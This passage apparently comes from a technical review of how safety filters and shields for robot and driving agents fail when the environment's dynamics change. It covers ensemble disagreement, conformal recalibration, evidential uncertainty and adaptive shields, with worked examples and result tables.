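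All these tests concern gaps in the training data. A change in the dynamics is harder to detect because u depends only on the current latent state and the proposed action, not on the outcome. If a floor becomes slippery but looks the same, the networks' predictions can still agree, like those of the canal models after the thaw. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) notes the same weakness in risk-assessment programs, where comparing models cannot reveal a drift that affects all of them identically.

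The score could still react indirectly, because Dreamer's latent state includes a summary of recent history. The scores in Push-T probably reacted this way when the block's friction changed. However, this works only if the summary retains evidence that the dynamics changed. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) points out that a safe and an unsafe state can have the same latent state, in which case a filter must treat them the same way.

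Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, tested a simulated car that moved 1.5 times as fast as in training inside a slippery zone. UNISafe's score stayed low at every position and heading, and the car hit the obstacle. Another filter adjusted its threshold when V was inconsistent with the imagined results, but V and those results came from the same outdated model. That car also hit the obstacle.

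A safe set that is correct for Seo and colleagues' car at one speed stops working when the car goes faster. At 1 m/s, the car turns in a circle with a radius of 0.8 metres. To miss an obstacle of radius 0.5 metres directly ahead, it has to start turning 1.02 metres from the obstacle's centre. At 1.5 m/s with the same turning rate, the circle's radius is 1.2 metres and the car has to start turning at 1.20 metres. A filter that still started the turn at 1.02 metres would let the car cut 12 centimetres into the obstacle.

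The conformal guarantee does not apply after the dynamics change, because it requires new trajectories to be exchangeable with the calibration recordings, meaning that their joint probability does not depend on their order. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) states the same assumption for a filter that keeps a robot from spilling a bottle. Even if the guarantee still held for the faster car, it would ensure only that most scores stay below the threshold, and most scores did stay below it while the car crashed.

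The assumption can fail without any change in the environment. *Calibrated for Which Policy?* (2026) examines how well a fixed world model stays calibrated when a different policy chooses the actions. A filter that overrides 38% of the steps changes the policy in this way. Statisticians can correct for a shift by reweighting the calibration data if they know or can estimate how much more or less likely each case has become. A robot can't estimate that for new dynamics before it has experienced them.

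Seo and colleagues assume no unknown disturbances during operation, and say that the model's prediction may still be wrong for a familiar transition. Their closest test of changed dynamics is a harder version of the block task with different block sizes, weights and friction. UNISafe's failure rate rose only from 20% to 22%, while LatentSafe's rose from 30% to 49%. UNISafe's result would be evidence against the argument if the world model had trained only on the original blocks, but they do not say whether they retrained it. The different block sizes are also visible to a camera, which may have made the inputs unfamiliar. In the Jenga set-up, they changed only appearances. The filter kept working with a recoloured block and halted after larger visual changes.

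### Recalibrating from observed errors

Cao and Bansal's own filter measures the world model's error as the distance between the latent state that the model predicted and the one that the encoder inferred from the next image. The filter collects these errors and uses a high quantile of them as the radius of a ball around the next prediction. It then searches the ball for the latent state with the lowest V and lets the task policy act only if even that value is high enough. The ball is a set-valued model of the next step, and it grows when the world model starts to predict badly.

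Adaptive conformal inference decides which quantile to use. The method aims for a fraction α of errors to exceed the radius, and after every step it updates a working value:

α_next = α_now + λ · (α − miss)

Here miss is 1 if the error exceeded the radius and 0 otherwise. With α = 0.1 and λ = 0.05, a miss lowers the working value by 0.045 and any other step raises it by 0.005. Lowering the value raises the quantile, which makes the ball larger. Three misses in a row take the working value from 0.1 to −0.035, at which point the formula makes the radius infinite.

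With these settings, the fraction of misses over T steps differs from α by at most 19/T, or about 2 percentage points in 1,000 steps. This bound holds for any sequence of errors, even if the dynamics change. However, an infinite ball would stop the robot from doing anything, so Cao and Bansal cap the radius at a value from calibration recordings. Their guarantee for the capped version again assumes that new trajectories are exchangeable with those recordings. If a change in the dynamics causes errors larger than the cap, the true state can lie outside the ball.

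The errors rose as soon as the car entered the slippery zone, the ball grew, and the filter steered the car away in time. But like the quadrotor's safe controller, this filter still relies on a value function and a fallback policy learned from the old dynamics. The ball covers only the error of one step, but the effect of the changed dynamics builds up over many steps. With the earlier numbers and 20 steps per second, the faster car travels 2.5 centimetres further than predicted in each step, but it has to turn 18 centimetres earlier. The filter may have succeeded because the ball also contained latent states that differed from the prediction in more than position.

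A distance between latent states can also fail to reveal the error that matters. Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, tested how well LeWorldModel predicts the effect of an action on a simulated runner's speed after five steps. The predicted change in the latent features pointed in roughly the right direction overall, but the part that represented speed was nearly perpendicular to the true change and 1.7 to 2.6 times too large. The predictions were worse than assuming the action had no effect.

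### How well disagreement tracks error

Even when the dynamics haven't changed, evidence is mixed on whether disagreement in large latent spaces reflects error. Berger and colleagues name UNISafe among the methods that assume disagreement reflects errors over long imagined sequences. In models of body measurements, disagreement and error grew together. In Dreamer, errors grew after both familiar and unfamiliar starts, but disagreement stayed low after a familiar start and soon faded after an unfamiliar one.

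UNISafe is partly protected when disagreement fades after an unfamiliar start. V depends on the worst margin along a sequence, so one early step above the threshold counts as a failure even if later steps look familiar. In operation, the filter also updates its latent state from a new image at every step. But UNISafe has no protection when error grows over a sequence in which no single step looks uncertain.

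Vakalis found that disagreement ranked errors well only near the training data. A correction based on how well the data supported each case made the ranking worse on new kinds of cases. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) reports a much better result for a robot that follows speed commands. Disagreement and error had a correlation of 0.995 after the researchers controlled for commanded speed and episode difficulty. In three ensembles they trained themselves, disagreement predicted error better than a simpler index in all 12 comparisons, but the advantage was statistically clear at only one of four forecast lengths.

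A score that tracks prediction error may still predict danger poorly. Wang (2026), in *Learning from World Feedback*, simulated a robot that uses laser distance measurements to avoid obstacles. Penalising plans for disagreement raised the collision rate from 26% to 34%. A penalty based on a network trained on past collisions lowered the rate to 14%, and one based on the smallest predicted distance to an obstacle lowered it to 1%. Disagreement was only weakly correlated with closeness to obstacles (0.11), so the disagreement penalty steered the robot towards predictable places, some of which were narrow corridors.

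UNISafe avoids part of this problem because it also has a classifier trained on failures, and it uses disagreement as a limit instead of a penalty to trade off against reward. An experiment by Seo and colleagues supports this design. They trained a policy for the block task with a penalty on disagreement, and it failed 63% of the time. Adding the UNISafe filter reduced this to 26%.

### Counting evidence instead of comparing networks

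Evidential learning estimates uncertainty with a single network, which saves the cost of an ensemble. The network gives an amount of evidence for each possible outcome as well as a prediction. Wen and colleagues define the uncertainty, which they call doubt, as

doubt = W / (W + S)

where S is the total evidence and W is a fixed weight for the prior. If the robot at the canal has crossed successfully six times, turned back twice and never fallen, S is 8. With W = 2, the doubt is 0.2. After 80 attempts with the same proportions, the prediction would be similar but the doubt would be 0.02.

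*Evidential Latent World Models for Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning* applies the idea in MUARL, an agent that plans with the world model TD-MPC2. Its planner penalises both predicted safety violations and model uncertainty, and adjusts the two penalties as it learns. In a simulated car task, evidential uncertainty was markedly better for detecting out-of-distribution inputs than stochastic ensembles or normalizing flows (networks that estimate how common an input is). On a set of navigation tasks, MUARL broke safety limits less than other methods while performing competitively.

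This advantage may not carry over to image-based models. Wen and colleagues added both kinds of uncertainty score to four world models and tested whether the scores distinguished the newly opened room in their maze. The table gives the AUROC.

| World model | Ensemble | Standard evidential network | Wen and colleagues' doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 0.33 | 0.48 | 0.77 |
| R2-Dreamer | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.83 |
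| EMERALD | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| OC-STORM | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.82 |

The standard evidential network did about as well as the ensemble, and on two of the models neither was better than chance. Wen and colleagues attribute the evidential network's weakness to its training. They proved that the usual loss cannot determine the total evidence, because very different totals can give the same prediction. Their own version therefore needs its penalty on unsupported evidence.

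Evidence gathered under the old dynamics still counts after a change. A robot with 10,000 recorded crossings has a doubt of 0.0002, and a thaw does not alter that number. In Wen and colleagues' model, every observation adds evidence, whether or not it agrees with the prediction, and they proved that a new observation can never raise the doubt. If the robot added each fall to its record, it would become slightly more certain every time the ice broke, as it would with a standard Bayesian prior.

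## Driving agents that restrict themselves when change outpaces learning

An agent that detects a change in its environment still needs time to learn the new dynamics. A driving program may detect that traffic is getting denser but reach a merge before its policy has adjusted. *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) proposes checking whether the agent can adapt in time. If it probably can't, the method penalises risky actions in training and uses a shield to block them on the road.

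A shield is a safety filter that checks each action against a safety rule and a model of the environment. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds. A pre-shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. A post-shield, which is the kind Tomashevskiy uses, replaces an unsafe action after the agent has chosen it.

### Comparing the coming change with past recoveries

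The method assumes an MDP with a hidden context, meaning conditions that affect the transition probabilities and safety costs but that the agent can't observe directly. In the driving tests, these conditions are traffic density, other drivers' speed and aggressiveness, and noise in the car's observations. A lane change that is safe among patient drivers can cause a crash among aggressive ones.

One neural network, the encoder, converts a window of recent transitions into a list of numbers that represents the current context. A second network forecasts the context ten updates ahead. The method then calculates

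A = distance between the forecast context and the current one

C = a high quantile of the past values of A after which the agent recovered

ρ = A / C

The agent counts as recovered if its rate of safety violations stayed below a set limit over the next 1,000 steps. Violations include collisions, gaps that are too small, and too little time before a likely collision. If ρ is above 1, the coming change is larger than nearly all the changes the agent has recovered from in time.

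The method then changes both the reward used in training and the highest risk that the shield permits:

adjusted reward = reward − β · max(0, ρ − 1) · risk of the action

risk limit = τ₀ − λ · max(0, ρ − 1)

Here β, λ and τ₀ are constants. If the agent's chosen action exceeds the risk limit, the shield replaces it with the lowest-risk action available.

Suppose a car is ten updates away from a merge, and the context is forecast to shift by 0.6 by the time it arrives. The agent has recovered from shifts of up to 0.4 over ten updates, or 0.04 per update. At that rate it needs 15 updates to adapt but has only ten, so ρ is 1.5. With τ₀ = 0.3 and λ = 0.2, the risk limit falls from 0.3 to 0.2.

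| Action | Risk | ρ = 1 (limit 0.3) | ρ = 1.5 (limit 0.2) | ρ = 2 (limit 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed up | 0.28 | Permitted | Blocked | Blocked |
| Keep the same speed | 0.22 | Permitted | Blocked | Blocked |
| Slow down | 0.12 | Permitted | Permitted | Blocked |

At ρ = 1.5, the shield makes the car slow down whatever the agent chooses. With β = 2, training also subtracts 0.28 from the reward for speeding up but only 0.12 from the reward for slowing down. Slowing down also gains time, since at half speed the car would reach the merge after 20 updates, more than the 15 it needs.

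At ρ = 2, every action exceeds the limit, so the car falls back again on the action with the lowest estimated risk and still slows down. A stricter limit therefore makes the shield intervene more often but doesn't change what it does. If the risk estimates rank the actions wrongly, a stricter limit makes the car take the wrong action more often.

### Merging into changing traffic

In Tomashevskiy's main experiment, a simulated car merges onto a highway, and the traffic conditions have a 50% chance of switching at every step. The agent is a deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates the long-term reward of each action. It trained for 20,000 steps with each of ten random seeds. The table gives the share of steps with a safety violation.

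| Agent | First 1,000 steps after a switch | 3,000 to 5,000 steps after a switch | Worst 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety mechanism | 6.90% | 6.98% | 8.40% |
| Reward penalty only | 5.60% | 5.98% | 4.15% |
| Shield only | 5.10% | 3.08% | 3.35% |
| Both | 4.40% | 4.02% | 5.35% |

The combination had the fewest violations in the first 1,000 steps after a switch, although its lead over the shield alone was within the margin of error. The shield alone did best on the other two measures.

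Some of these figures can't be right as defined. For the agents with only a penalty or only a shield, the reported violation rate is lower in the worst stretch of 1,000 steps than in the average stretch of that length.

The experiment also can't measure how an agent recovers from a single change. Switches came every two steps on average, so the 1,000 steps after any switch contain about 500 more, and the first column is close to an average over the whole run. Tomashevskiy acknowledges that other switches fall within these windows. The combined method also had fewer violations than the unprotected agent when switches were rarer, but even the setting with the fewest switches had about ten per 1,000 steps.

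If the context changes at every step and is equally likely to move to any of the other conditions, knowing the current condition changes the probabilities for ten steps later by less than 0.1 percentage points. The best forecast is then the long-run average, so A measures how unusual the current traffic is rather than how much it is about to change.

The paper reports no rewards and doesn't test a shield with a fixed risk limit, so it doesn't show how much performance the method gives up, or whether comparing change with adaptation speed is better than always using a strict shield.

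### Average cost and the risk of each action

Safe reinforcement learning often limits an agent's average total cost. If the limit is 0.1 collisions per trip, a policy that crashes on one trip in ten stays within it. The policy can still take a very dangerous action if the rest of its driving is safe enough. A per-action constraint instead rules out any action whose risk at that moment exceeds a set limit.

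Tomashevskiy's *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) converts a budget into limits on individual actions:

limit for the next action = remaining budget / remaining steps

A budget of 2 over 100 steps gives an initial limit of 0.02. If the agent uses 1.5 in the first 50 steps, the limit falls to 0.01. The total stays within the budget if no action exceeds its limit, which requires a sufficiently safe action to always be available.

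The limit also rises if the agent is careful. After 98 steps without any cost, the last two actions may cost 1 each, so the formula would permit a crash if a collision costs 1. The method reduces the limit in dense or rapidly changing traffic, but a designer would still need a separate rule against collisions.

In four simulated driving tasks, this shield reduced the average collision rate from 8.2% to 0.7%, but the benefit varied widely. In the merging task at the highest level of change, the rate fell only from 2.5% to 2.0%. The unshielded agent crashed more often in unchanging traffic (10%), so the level of change poorly predicted how dangerous the task was.

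*Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) presents LILAC+, which requires every action to satisfy three constraints. The first adjusts rules, such as the minimum gap, to suit current and forecast traffic. The second becomes stricter when ρ exceeds 1. The third divides the remaining budget among the remaining steps and lowers the resulting per-step limit when predicted risk or ρ is high.

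The main comparison, again in the merging task, includes the fixed constraints and rewards missing from the adjustment-speed paper:

| Agent | Safety violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| No constraints | 165.10 | 177.56 |
| Fixed constraints | 4.76 | 119.48 |
| LILAC+ | 1.55 | 109.70 |

Fixed constraints prevented 97% of the violations but lowered the reward by a third. LILAC+, which uses adaptive constraints, prevented two-thirds of the remaining violations and lowered the reward by a further 8%. Most of the benefit therefore came from having constraints at all. Tomashevskiy reports that the three adaptive constraints worked better together than in partial combinations. However, LILAC+ gets the current traffic conditions directly from the simulator, and a real car would have to infer them.

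### Planning for a range of forecasts

Tomashevskiy's *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a later method that comes closer to a set-valued model. The method assumes that the context changes only between episodes, and it uses past forecast errors to put a range around its forecast of the context. A safety filter accepts only sequences of actions that keep enough distance from other vehicles under the worst context it finds in that range. If no sequence passes, the car takes a cautious action such as braking in its lane.

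The table gives results for the merging task with a 30% chance of a new context in each episode, averaged over two learning algorithms.

| Agent | Collision rate | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| No safety mechanism | 17.52% | 10.47 |
| Fixed constraint | 6.72% | 9.89 |
| Constraint based on context | 2.74% | 10.91 |
| Forecast without a calibrated range | 2.03% | 10.51 |
| Full method | 0.21% | 11.73 |

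Forecasting alone helped only a little. Adding the calibrated range reduced collisions by about 90%, which suggests that caution about the forecast mattered more than the forecast itself. The full method also earned more reward than the unprotected agent, presumably because a crash ends an episode early.

Tomashevskiy also reports large reductions in collisions on three other road layouts. However, the averages listed for highway driving exactly match those in the detailed merging results, so some of the data may be mislabelled. The same researcher conducted all four studies in the same driving simulator, so the approach still needs independent tests.

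### When the forecast or the calibration is out of date

The forecaster is a learned model, so it can also become outdated. If it was not trained on snow, it may predict little change in the context as snow begins to fall. A is then small, ρ stays below 1, and the shield keeps its loosest limit as the road becomes dangerous. In the adjustment-speed paper, Tomashevskiy records how far each forecast was from the context the encoder later inferred, but uses this error only to check the forecaster. An agent could treat a run of large errors as a prior-data conflict and tighten the limit. This would still fail if the encoder represented snow as a familiar kind of traffic.

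C, the estimate of what the agent can adapt to, has a different weakness, because its formula uses only successful recoveries. Suppose the agent recovered from 94 shifts smaller than 0.4 and from six shifts of 0.8, but failed to recover from 50 others of 0.8. The 95% quantile of the successes is 0.8, so the next shift of that size would have a ρ of 1 and trigger no extra caution, although the agent had failed to recover from 50 of 56 such shifts. In LILAC+, a single lucky recovery can have the same effect, because Tomashevskiy sets the capacity to the largest recent shift that the agent handled without its fallback action.

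C also reflects how well the agent learned in the past. Neural networks can lose some of their ability to learn during long training, which would make an old value of C too high. Tomashevskiy stresses that C is a practical threshold and doesn't measure this loss.

Finally, A measures the size of a change, not whether it makes driving more dangerous. The agent may become as cautious when traffic is about to thin out as when traffic is about to get denser.

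### Shields built on outdated dynamics

Könighofer and colleagues emphasise that a shield's guarantees are "always relative to the world model". The water tank example in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) shows how an outdated model can make a shield unsafe. The tank holds 100 litres, and its valve, once opened, lets in up to 2 litres per second for at least three seconds. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve when the tank contains more than 93 litres. If a new pump raises the inflow to 3 litres per second, opening the valve at 93 litres could add 9 litres and overflow the tank.

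The shield that Alshiekh and colleagues propose can also stop protecting the agent once the model has proved wrong. They compute it by solving a game between the agent and its environment, which the agent wins if it stays safe or if the environment does something the model rules out. They include the second condition because the shield only has to work where the model is correct. After the environment does something the model rules out, the shield permits every action, which is the opposite of switching to a cautious policy after a prior-data conflict. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) describes a related gap in its own shields, whose behaviour is undefined when the environment doesn't match the model.

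*Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency* (Stolz, Lüntzel and colleagues, 2026) tested outdated shields on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal among ten obstacles. The shield kept the robot at least its braking distance away from each obstacle. Weaker brakes or a heavier robot lengthen this distance, so a shield that still uses the old values steps in too late, as the quadrotor's filter does when a fan pushes the vehicle down.

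When the researchers changed the robot without updating the shield, it collided mainly when it was heavy or had weak brakes. Updating the shield eliminated the collisions, even without retraining the agent. The updated shield intervened more often when the brakes were weak, but gave the robot more freedom when they were strong, which helped it reach the goal. The simulator supplied the correct new values, which a real robot would have to measure or infer.

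*Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues, 2025) proposes a shield that infers the new dynamics from recent transitions. Its model predicts the next state with a weighted sum of functions learned in advance and recalculates the weights as new data arrive. The shield subtracts a margin for prediction error from each action's safety score. In simulated tests with gravity, friction and mass outside the training range, combining this shield with safer training gave a consistently good balance between high reward and few safety violations.

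Kwon and colleagues proved that the long-run rate of violations is at most

δ + ε · (1 − δ)

where δ is the probability that the prediction error exceeds its estimated bound and ε is the probability that the shield fails to find a safe action. With δ at 2% and ε at 10%, the limit is 11.8%, so accurate predictions are of little use if the agent often has no safe action left. Kwon and colleagues also warn of "false confidence" when the data used to train the functions don't cover extreme dynamics well.

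If the agent learns of the change too late, every action may be unsafe, even with a correct shield. The shield then picks the action with the best safety score, even though that action fails the test. Könighofer and colleagues note that no shield can exist without a safe action, and that the practical solution is to lower the safety requirement if possible. For a car already too close to the vehicle ahead, braking may reduce the damage without preventing the crash.

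Updating a shield also makes learning harder to analyse. Könighofer and colleagues explain that an algorithm that converges in an ordinary MDP also converges with a shield if the shield's restrictions stay fixed. When a shield tightens, the same choice by the agent can lead to a different action, so the agent has to adapt to the new restrictions as well as the changed environment.
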